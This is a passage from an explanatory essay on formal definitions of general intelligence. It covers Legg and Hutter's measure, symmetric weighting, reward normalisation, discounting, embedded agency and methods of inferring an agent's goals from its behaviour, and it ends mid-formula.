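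Simplicity can also be defined in more than one way. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing Legg and Hutter's weights with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which favours environments a computer can produce quickly. Legg and Hutter also mention the Speed Prior as a way to get a computable measure. They remark that people would not usually call a very short program simple if it takes an enormous time to run.

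Weighting goals by the Speed Prior would change which goals count. Suppose an environment rewards an agent for every chess move that is the best possible against perfect play. Given a program for chess, this goal takes few extra bits to specify, since the program only has to search every possible continuation. But the search would take far longer than the age of the universe, so the Speed Prior gives the goal almost no weight. Rewarding an ordinary checkmate takes few extra bits and little computation.

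Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposed measuring simplicity by how easily a community of embodied agents can communicate something to one another, to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism". Among people, making tea is a simple goal because speaker and listener both know what cups are for. A community with different bodies would find different goals easy to describe. The rule does not mention humans, but anyone who applies it has to choose a community, and how human-centred the weights are depends on that choice.

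### Pairing each goal with its opposite

Alexander and Hutter require only that a goal and its exact opposite have the same weight. They don't try to settle the weight of every goal. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so rewards can be negative as well as positive. Every environment μ then has a twin, μ̄, which is identical except that all rewards have the opposite sign. If an agent gets a positive reward for entering the kitchen in μ, it gets a negative reward of the same size for doing so in μ̄.

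An agent π has a twin as well. Its twin, π̄, responds to each reward as π would respond to a punishment of the same size, and the other way round. If π repeats whatever earned it a reward, π̄ repeats whatever earned it a punishment. When the agent's twin meets the environment's twin, the two reversals cancel out. The same actions follow with the same probabilities, and only the sign of the total changes:

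V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

A reference machine is *symmetric* if K(μ) = K(μ̄) for every computable environment μ. Alexander and Hutter prove that any universal machine can be turned into a symmetric one, given a suitable way of encoding signals. Every program on the new machine must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. After NEG, it does the same but reverses the rewards. An environment and its twin therefore have shortest programs of equal length that differ only in the keyword. Legg and Veness had already used an extra bit in this way.

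On such a machine, one can work out the score of π̄ by taking the environments in pairs. What π̄ earns in μ is minus what π earns in μ̄, and μ and μ̄ have the same weight. Adding up over all environments gives:

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way whatever their sign, so it is its own twin. Its score must therefore equal its own negative, so the score is 0.

A small case shows how this works. An agent presses one of two buttons, twice. In one environment the left button pays 1/2 each time and the right button costs 1/2, and in the twin environment these are reversed. A learner presses left first, then stays with left if it was rewarded and switches if it was punished:

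| | Left pays, right costs | Left costs, right pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An agent that always presses left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The learner's twin | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Symmetry removes the credit an agent gets for behaviour that ignores rewards. In Legg and Hutter's version, every agent gains something from environments that give reward regardless of what it does. On a symmetric machine, each of these environments has a twin that punishes regardless, and the two cancel. Deep Blue, which plays to win whatever rewards it receives, scores exactly 0, the same as an agent that presses buttons at random. Leike and Hutter's heaven-and-hell environment also cancels with its twin. The agent can't tell which of the two it is in before its first action, so its expected gain in one equals its expected loss in the other. An agent that does nothing scores 0 on every symmetric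 machine, so it can't come first unless every agent scores 0.

One might accept only the weaker principle that an agent should score 0 if swapping rewards and punishments would make no difference to its behaviour. Alexander and colleagues proved that this already implies full symmetry. An agent could toss a fair coin at the start, then act as π if it lands heads and as π̄ if it lands tails. Swapping rewards and punishments only swaps the roles of heads and tails, so the principle gives this agent a score of 0. Its score is also the average of Υ(π) and Υ(π̄), so Υ(π̄) must equal −Υ(π).

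Symmetry leaves most of the weighting open. It makes wanting to be in the kitchen count as much as wanting to be out of it, but both can count a thousand times as much as wanting to be in the hall. The chess machine can also be made symmetric, with one environment that rewards winning and another that rewards losing. An agent would have to work out from its rewards which of the two it was in, but after that its score would depend almost entirely on chess.

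Alexander and Hutter suggest further symmetries. For example, one can build a machine on which every score stays the same when the buttons are relabelled for both the agent and the environments. This rules out favouring "left" over "right". But no relabelling of buttons turns a goal about chess into a goal about tea, so these symmetries can't determine how to weight the two goals against each other.

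The score of 0 for ignoring rewards also has a drawback. A brilliant engineer who pursues their own projects regardless of reward gets the same score as a stone. Alexander and Hutter consider using the absolute value of Υ, because someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know the answers. They regard the absolute value as an equally valid measure of a different ability, that of pushing rewards to either extreme. It would give credit to an agent that seeks punishment, but the engineer would still score 0.

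### Goals that occur in the world

Giving opposite goals equal weight also does not match nature, where many creatures look for food and almost none try to avoid it. A measure could instead weight goals by how often they occur in a given world. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes a measure that allows this, called *pragmatic general intelligence*. It is meant to be closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combines some generality with some specialisation.

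*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), in which Goertzel restates the measure, defines a goal as a function that turns a history into a reward. Unlike Legg and Hutter's agents, Goertzel's receive the goal as an input, alongside their observations and rewards, so they need not guess it. Leaving out a term for the length of time over which it makes sense to judge each goal, the formula is:

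Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g), for every environment μ and goal g

Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal g in that environment. Separating the two makes the choice of goals explicit, whereas in Υ it is implicit in the length of a program. It also lets the weight of a goal vary with the environment, so making tea can have a high weight in a kitchen and zero weight on the sea bed.

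The formula does not specify γ, and the choice can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose a person succeeds at catching moths in the dark 10% of the time and at following a map 90% of the time, while a bat succeeds 90% and 0% of the time. If catching moths has 95% of the weight, as it might in a world of bats, the person scores 0.14 and the bat about 0.86. If following a map has 95% of the weight, the person scores 0.86 and the bat about 0.05.

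Counting the goals that creatures actually have would not settle γ, because the result depends on how the goals are counted. Counting by individual would give most of the weight to bacteria, if bacteria have goals, while counting by what anyone will pay for would include only human goals. Even a count restricted to people needs a rule for dividing goals, since getting to work could be one goal or a hundred small ones. The weights would also change over time, so Deep Blue would be rated more intelligent during a craze for chess even if the machine stayed the same. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not need revising whenever technology changed, but a measure based on current goals would have to be revised.

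For many purposes these are not serious objections. Someone who wants to know whether a system can run a hospital pharmacy should weight the goals of a hospital pharmacy. Such a measure favours human concerns because its user chose those goals, and anyone can inspect the weights. But its scores measure only how well an agent does at those goals, and it would be a mistake to read them as a ranking of minds in general.

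One of Goertzel's two variations, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides success by the computing resources an agent uses, so an agent scoring 0.5 with one unit of computation ranks above an agent scoring 0.9 with two. Legg and Hutter reject this as a definition of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

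The other variation, *intellectual breadth*, uses entropy to measure how evenly an agent's success is spread across settings and goals. If an agent does equally well at reaching the hall and reaching the kitchen, and the two goals have equal weight, its breadth is 1 bit. Dividing the kitchen into nine cells that share its weight equally raises the breadth to about 2.6 bits, although the kitchen as a whole still has half the weight and the agent is no better or worse at anything. An agent that is equally poor at everything can also have a very high breadth, so breadth is useful only alongside a measure of success.

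### How large the rewards are

Even if everyone agreed on how much weight each goal should have, the size of its rewards would still affect the score, because Υ adds up rewards from different environments. For any environment, Υ also includes a copy in which every reward is a tenth as large. The best policy is the same in both, but at equal weight the copy contributes only a tenth as much to the score. The reference machine determines which of the two has the shorter program.

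Alexander and Hutter note that an agent that fully knows how its environment gives rewards would behave the same way if a designer added a constant to every reward, unless the agent could end the game. For example, a player should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should leave at once if 1 dollar is subtracted from every payout, so that the machine always pays between −1 and 0.

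Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward prevents any single environment from swamping the others through huge rewards, but it does not put goals on the same scale. An environment in which the best possible total is 0.1 obeys the cap and still counts for a tenth of what it might. The obvious remedy is to normalise, by giving the worst possible policy a score of 0 in every environment and the best possible policy a score of 1:

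normalised score = (V − worst possible V) / (best possible V − worst possible V)

Capping and normalising can rank agents differently. Suppose two goals have equal weight, and the worst possible total is 0 for both:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, best possible total 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Goal 2, best possible total 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| **Sum with the cap alone** | **0.63** | **0.58** |
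| **Sum after normalising** | **0.9** | **1.3** |

A leads if the tester only caps the rewards, and B leads after normalising. Suppose the second goal also has a hidden jackpot that raises its best possible total to 1, and neither agent finds it. Normalising then leaves that goal's scores at 0.03 and 0.08, so A leads again, even though both agents behaved as before.

Normalising also magnifies trivial differences. If the scores of the best and worst policies in an environment differ by a millionth, the formula stretches that difference over the whole range from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, it divides by zero. A tester could set the score of a random agent to 0 instead of the worst policy's, but a random agent's behaviour depends on how the actions are listed, which is the same problem as with the divided kitchen. For example, adding a second button that does the same as "left" makes the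 agent go left more often.

Alexander's proposal to treat environments as voters avoids the problem of scale, because a vote records only which agent earned more. But a narrow win then counts as much as an overwhelming one. In the example above, A and B would each win one vote. Dividing a kind of goal more finely also gives it more votes, at least if the number of voters is finite.

Economists face a similar problem when they compare welfare between people. A person's choices between gambles fix their utilities relative to one another, but not the unit or the zero point. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten doesn't change her choices, but a government that maximises the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities will now mostly do what Ann wants. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle such comparisons. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to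 1 gives an answer, but it makes a person with mild preferences count as much as one in desperate need, just as normalising gives extra weight to an environment where little is at stake.

When we compare how much outcomes matter to different people, we can draw on more than their choices. Most of us are confident that a broken leg is worse for Ann than a mosquito bite is for Bob, because we know something about pain. We have no similar basis for judging how much a reward of 0.1 in a test environment matters. If the test is meant to predict how useful or dangerous a system will be to people, its designers can set the rewards by what is at stake for people, which is a good reason for a human-centred scale. But the scale is arbitrary if the test is meant to compare minds of every kind, because designers then have no such stakes to use.

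## Assumptions about signals, time and the boundary of the agent

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols from fixed lists, and the agent receives its rewards through this exchange. The environment cannot tamper with the agent. Some of these arrangements affect which agents do well, even though they look like matters of format.

### Symbols and turns

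Legg and Hutter illustrate an agent's perceptions with three possibilities, "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1, and "hot" with a reward of 0.3. In the formula these words are only labels, so an agent has to learn from experience that warm comes between cold and hot, which a person reading the words already knows. If the tester showed three unfamiliar squiggles instead, the person would lose that advantage, although the environment would be the same.

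Pictures make a bigger difference. A photograph of 100 by 100 dots is a list of 10,000 symbols. If the tester rearranges the dots in the same way in every photograph, the list carries as much information as before, and a program that ignores which dots are neighbours learns from it just as well, but a person sees only noise.

Υ includes both arrangements. It also includes every version of each environment in which a computable rule swaps the symbols, usually with less weight for complicated rules. But nobody can feed bare symbols to a person, so a tester has to turn them into something to see, hear or touch. The tester's choice of sense will suit some test-takers better than others, as with the rats that learn best by smell. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), thinks it would be pointless to set human problems for a robot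 whose sensors and limbs are completely unlike ours, even if it were highly intelligent.

Mathematically, the finite lists are only a convention, since a tester can record a sound or a temperature as finely as necessary. In practice, they suit computer programs, which can read symbols directly, whereas a person's score depends on the interface.

Legg and Hutter say that turn-taking is "not a serious restriction". They are right that it can describe a fast-moving world, as long as the steps are short and "do nothing" is one of the actions. But the environment always waits for the agent's answer, so a program that needs a century for each action scores the same as one that takes the same actions instantly. Turn-taking therefore favours slow agents, whether they are people competing with fast machines or programs that need enormous amounts of computation. Adding a time limit would mean choosing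 its length. People take about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal, so a limit of a thousandth of a second would make every human appear unresponsive.

### How soon success has to come

Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at about step 640. Which of them did better depends on how much later rewards count.

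Geometric discounting multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is 10 steps away and about 0.004 when it is 100 steps away. An agent that discounts like this plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter object that some task always needs a longer horizon. Five steps are enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess. They also considered a "near-harmonic" discount, which divides the reward at step i by i². If a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1, the two agents compare as follows:

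| Discount | Agent that settles for 0.9 | Agent that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Near-harmonic, 1/i² | 0.90 | 0.21 |

Under the near-harmonic discount, the agent's horizon grows with its age. The steps after step k have a combined weight of about 1/k, and those after step 2k have about half that. At step k, half of the remaining weight therefore lies within the next k steps, so the agent looks about k steps ahead. Legg and Hutter find this appealing partly because people aged k seem not to plan much more than k years ahead.

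This is an odd argument for a definition meant to cover every kind of mind. But the discount itself contains no human number, and it would work in the same proportions for a mayfly or a computer that runs for a million years. Legg and Hutter's more important reason for using it is that they don't have to choose a time scale. The discount still heavily favours early rewards. The first reward has 61% of the total weight, and in their set-up it arrives before the agent has done anything.

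Legg and Hutter chose neither geometric nor harmonic discounting. They instead capped the total reward at 1 and let each environment set its own schedule of rewards. The measure still favours early success. Suppose an environment gives no reward until step n and then gives 1. For most values of n near a million, specifying n takes about 20 bits, which divides the environment's weight by about a million. The reference machine now determines how much a delay reduces that weight. Some critics objected that there is no reason why total reward in the universe should be capped. Legg and Hutter replied that geometric or harmonic discounting would be a simple way to impose a cap, but geometric discounting would require them to choose a discount rate, which they had wanted to avoid.

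Hibbard's complaint about lucky early actions arises because weights over time multiply weights over environments. If a 10-bit environment gives half of its total reward for the right first action, an agent that happens to start with that action gains 2^(−10) × 1/2 = 2^(−11). Fully mastering a 30-bit environment adds at most 2^(−30), so the lucky start adds as much to the agent's score as mastering 524,288 such environments. The luck cancels out only if the reference machine gives equal weight to a matching environment in which a different first action is right.

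Hibbard also points out that agents need longer to learn complex environments. If the same time weights apply everywhere, even the best agents will earn almost no reward in the hardest ones. He would let the weights vary between environments, so that agents have longer to learn the more complex ones. The cap on total reward allows this but does not require it.

How long a test should give an agent depends partly on what one means by intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may take only patience, since an agent could try a vast number of answers. They conclude that intelligence is learning as quickly as the problem allows. Wang separates learning from performance more sharply and would measure how fast a system's scores improve. On that view, a program that always scores 90 is skilled, but one that improves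 from 10 to 50 is more intelligent, even though adding up the scores would rank the first program higher.

Giving early steps so much weight favours agents that already have the right habits. A person has a large advantage in a test that resembles ordinary life, but may have none when the symbols are unfamiliar.

### Whether thinking should cost anything

Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already has them, so the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter do not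 care whether an agent uses such a table or a clever algorithm, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The main reason, given in Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, is that every actual system has finite hardware and can hold and process only a limited amount of data at a time. AIXI does not meet this definition because it has unlimited computation, and neither does Block's table, because it never adapts.

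Hibbard finds Wang's argument convincing and cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information. A table with an entry for every possible string of 64 letters would need more bits than that.

Turn-taking also weakens the claim that limits are superfluous. A real agent's limited memory affects its behaviour and therefore its score, but its slowness does not affect its score, because the environment waits for each action. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remark that a real agent designed to do best on this measure would compute for ever and never act. Legg and Hutter can still answer that speed and intelligence are different virtues, and they call efficiency a key goal of AI research.

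Including computing limits requires further choices. Orseau and Ring describe the computer scientist Stuart Russell's earlier proposal, *bounded optimality*, which judges programs on a particular computer. Each program gets a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second, to continue calculating before each action, and the computer substitutes a default action if no answer is ready. Suppose a thorough chess program needs a tenth of a second per move and a quick one needs a thousandth. The quick program will probably win on this computer because its opponent keeps missing the deadline, but the thorough one will probably win on a computer a hundred times as fast.

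*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, observes that his definition is an abstraction from human intelligence and suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. The human origin seems harmless here, since real machines have limits too. Ignoring limits mostly favours machines with a lot of computing power. If limits are included, the result depends on which resource is measured. Measuring energy would favour people, whose brains run on about 20 watts, while measuring time would usually favour computers.

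### An agent inside its world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI "a Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who thought that mind and matter were separate substances. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and does not exist inside it. The definition of Υ places every agent outside its environment in the same way, so an environment can withhold rewards for ever, but it cannot kill the agent or alter its memory.

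This is a reasonable convention for a short test in a safe room. But it gives no credit for self-preservation, which matters more to animals than to a program that engineers look after, so any bias it has would favour machines.

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside the environment in two stages. First they give the environment access to the agent's code and memory. At each time step the agent proposes its own next policy, and the environment determines what that policy will be. Under Υ, two agents that always behave alike get the same score, but an environment that can read their code can reward them differently. It can give one particular agent a reward of 0 at every time step and all other agents a reward of 1, or it can reward only agents that are built like a human brain.

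In the second step, the environment also does the agent's computing, so the agent can have no more speed or memory than its world provides. The value of the agent's future is then:

V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) × [γ_t × u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)], for every possible π_t

Here π_t is the agent's entire state at step t, and ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent into that state, given its earlier ones. The function u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step t. Designers choose only the starting state, π₁, which may be at most l bits long. The best agent is the starting state with the highest value.

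Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and u is 1 while a pattern they call its "heart" survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn to avoid them. But in an otherwise empty grid, a motionless block of four live cells lasts for ever. Whether a high score requires any intelligence therefore depends on the world, and so on ρ.

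Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". Their version also requires choosing u, the time weights and l, so it involves at least as many choices as Υ. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objects that the framework provides no way to calculate ρ because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter say the framework seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

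Building such an agent would be difficult too. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the world. Some simple designs reason incorrectly and can put off an important task forever. Wyeth and Hutter found a different problem when they made AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. In one test environment, the reward is a copy of the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match its action. It might never choose those sequences, so the failure may not matter in practice.

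It is also unclear where an embedded agent ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that even the best policy can depend on which one we choose. For example, Legg and Hutter's basic learner could learn to alternate between two actions if we counted a notepad recording its last action as part of the learner. The same question arises for a person with pen and paper, or a language model with a calculator. Testers will usually draw a person's boundary at the skin, but programs have no equivalent. A tester who lets a computer use its disk but doesn't let a person use a notebook gives the computer an advantage.

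*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that the idea of intelligent software is dualist. Bennett writes a program's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world. The same file could play chess on one processor and produce gibberish on another, so any claim about f₁ alone is subjective. Bennett's main example is AIXI's dependence on the reference machine.

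Bennett's point is fair about software, but Υ scores policies, which are ways of behaving. If a program behaves differently on two processors, Υ treats the results as two agents. The reference machine sets the weights and does not run the agent. As an objection to Υ, Bennett's argument therefore adds little to what Leike and Hutter had proved.

Bennett's alternative treats mind, body and environment as one system and describes tasks in a finite vocabulary, as inputs with correct outputs. Learners should choose the *weakest* policy that fits their experience, the one that rules out least. If someone has learned only that eating blue berries is a mistake, "avoid blue berries" is weaker than "avoid blue and purple berries". Bennett proves that this rule is best if all tasks are equally likely, and says that any other assumption would mean the environment favours some goals. But the number of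 tasks depends on how the vocabulary divides up the world, so weighting them equally is a convention, as it was for goals when the robot's kitchen was divided into nine cells.

Recent work on embedded agents raises the possibility that no single set of weights would apply to all agents. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict whole universes that include themselves. A universe has a shorter description if the agent and its surroundings share some of their code. The paper measures this similarity roughly as:

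similarity ≈ K(agent) + K(environment) − K(universe containing both)

Suppose the agent and the environment take 1,000 bits each to describe, but only 1,050 bits together. Given the agent, describing the environment takes about 50 more bits, so the environment's weight is about 2^(−50) instead of 2^(−1,000). The paper proposes a theory of agents, not a test, but a test that used these weights would examine each agent mainly in environments that resembled it, such as human-like environments for humans.

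*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the environment as the reference machine. The environment can carry out any computation, as the Game of Life can, and the agent is a pattern inside it that always has less capacity than the whole. All agents in one world therefore share a reference machine, and no one has to pick a programming language. If our physics can serve as such a machine, people and computers could share it. The resulting measure would be centred on our universe and would not settle how to compare agents from different universes.

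## Working out which goals a system already has

A cat that ignores the tester's treats and works out how to open a window shows some intelligence, but it gets no credit under Υ, because the reward channel works only on agents that want the reward. Judging the cat by what it wants instead requires *goal attribution*, which is inferring from a system's behaviour or structure which goals, if any, it is pursuing.

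### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) describes a way to score a system by its own preferences. The tester ranks all possible outcomes in the system's order of preference, then counts how many are at least as good as the one it reached:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as preferred as the one reached / all outcomes)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system reaches its fourth favourite, the fraction of outcomes it likes at least as much is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the score is 8 bits. Each further bit halves the chance of doing at least as well by luck.

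The formula works only if the tester already knows how the system ranks the outcomes. If the tester puts whatever happened at the top of the ranking, the fraction becomes 1/1,024 and the score rises to 10 bits, the maximum. Any system can get the maximum score this way, including a stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill. Yudkowsky raises the problem himself, asking how anyone knows, when 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string, that a mind didn't want exactly that string.

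His answer is that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. Naming the string as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. By contrast, the claim that a commuter wants to get home is short, and it predicts where she will be at seven o'clock whichever roads are closed. There must also be no simpler mechanical description, which rules out attributing a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads. Goals are useful when an observer can't predict a system's individual steps but can predict where it will end up.

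The score also depends on how likely each outcome was to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, calls this the default distribution and interprets it as what would happen if the system did nothing or took some default action, so somebody has to decide what counts as doing nothing. If the four best outcomes together had a one-in-two chance of happening anyway, reaching the fourth best scores 1 bit instead of 8.

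Yudkowsky points out that people set this default by their own abilities. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thinks this is one reason why people say that machines have made no progress towards intelligence. A default distribution based on what humans find easy would build human abilities into the score. Counting outcomes avoids that, but the count depends on how finely the tester divides them, as it did with the robot's kitchen.

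### The intentional stance

The idea of attributing goals because they help with prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The *design stance* relies on how it is meant to work, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent that will do what serves its desires, given its beliefs.

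*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a network trained to play the board game Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

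Dennett's approach doesn't require the system to resemble a person, but how useful it is to describe a system as having goals depends on the observer. Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as it would the moving parts of a machine, without mentioning goals. It would be odd to conclude that humans therefore have no goals, so usefulness to a given observer seems better as evidence of goals than as a definition of them.

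### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

The intentional stance assumes rationality, but people make mistakes. An observer therefore has to decide which of a person's actions reflect what the person wants and which are errors. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program tries to infer rewards from behaviour, the usual solution is to assume the behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from random errors.

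Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R, which says what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all its biases. Together these must produce the observed policy:

p(R) = π

Many different pairs do so. Take a man who sets his alarm for six every evening, then switches it off every morning and sleeps until eight:

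| Reading | What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To get up early | Plans well at night, has little willpower in the morning |
| Rational | To set the alarm at night and switch it off in the morning | Always does what he wants most |
| Anti-rational | To avoid doing either of those things | Always does what he wants least |
| No preferences | Nothing | Sets the alarm and switches it off regardless |

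All four readings fit everything he does. Watching him for longer won't help us choose between them, because each can fit whatever he would do in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner.

Choosing the simplest reading also fails to identify the man's goals. Suppose a complete description of his behaviour takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that together produce this behaviour must contain nearly a million bits, since running the planner on the reward yields the full description. The reading without preferences needs those million bits and a short instruction to ignore the reward. The rational reading needs them plus a rule that rewards whatever he does. So these odd readings are within a few bits of the simplest possible one. The ordinary reading has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large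 each mistake is, which probably takes more bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They do prove the case of reversed goals, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Any pair (p, R) has a twin (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the opposite and the planner reverses whatever goal it is given. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the twin's description is longer only by two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the man wants to get up early or wants to avoid it.

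Anyone who wants to score a system by its own goals faces a serious problem, because the score depends on what the observer counts as a goal and what as a mistake. The man who oversleeps and a stone both succeed perfectly on the rational reading and fail completely on the anti-rational one.

### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

One can rule out reversed goals by defining a goal as whatever a system's behaviour tends to bring about. An agent that reliably achieves R then wants R and not its opposite. This convention is reasonable and gives humans no special place. Taken strictly, though, it leaves no room for failure, so a man who regularly sleeps through his alarm until eight would count as wanting to sleep until eight.

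Another reply is to assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that the agent is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes random mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that such an agent's behaviour determines its rewards almost completely if the observer knows the environment and the discount rate. The remaining uncertainty is limited to adjustments that cancel out, such as a bonus for entering a room that is offset by later deductions. But human errors are often systematic. The man switches off his alarm every morning, and an observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that he likes doing so.

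One could also treat apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for a limited brain in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goal is evolutionary fitness, which it clearly is not. For example, people use contraception.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it, which they call *normative assumptions*. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, but the assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, from 1974, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

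A tester can fairly use human assumptions to interpret a human, but has much less reason to expect them to hold for an octopus or a program.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues wanted a "mostly non-anthropocentric" definition of agency, based on how well each kind of explanation predicts behaviour. An observer compares two hypotheses. A *device* responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, much like the man with no preferences. An *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal, apart from occasional random errors. The observer starts by giving each a probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule:

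P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allowed more than 10^14 different rules.

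| What the triangle does | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

These results agree with common sense, and the method can recognise an agent that pursues its goal badly. But the results depend on the observer's inputs, including the starting probability that the system is an agent. The straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device, yet an observer who started with a one-in-a-million chance of an agent would raise it to only about 0.1%. More evidence can overcome a bad starting probability, so it is the least worrying of the inputs.

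The list of goals matters more. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the odds became about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. The triangle that turned at walls might also have looked like an agent if "stay close to the walls" had been on the list.

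Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that covers every computable device and goal, giving more weight to simpler ones. This removes the need for the short list, but the result again depends on the choice of reference machine. A device can imitate any agent by including a program that does the agent's planning, so the advantage of the agent hypothesis can never exceed the length of that program. If slow computation counts against devices but planning doesn't count against agents, nearly everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by doubling the number of bits counted for each agent's goal, which is sensible but not required by the theory.

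### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

A measure that comes in degrees avoids having to divide the world into agents and devices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The observer models the system as noisily rational and picks the noise level that predicts best. For a single choice, the score is:

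average of ln(probability the model gives to the chosen action) − ln(probability under random choice)

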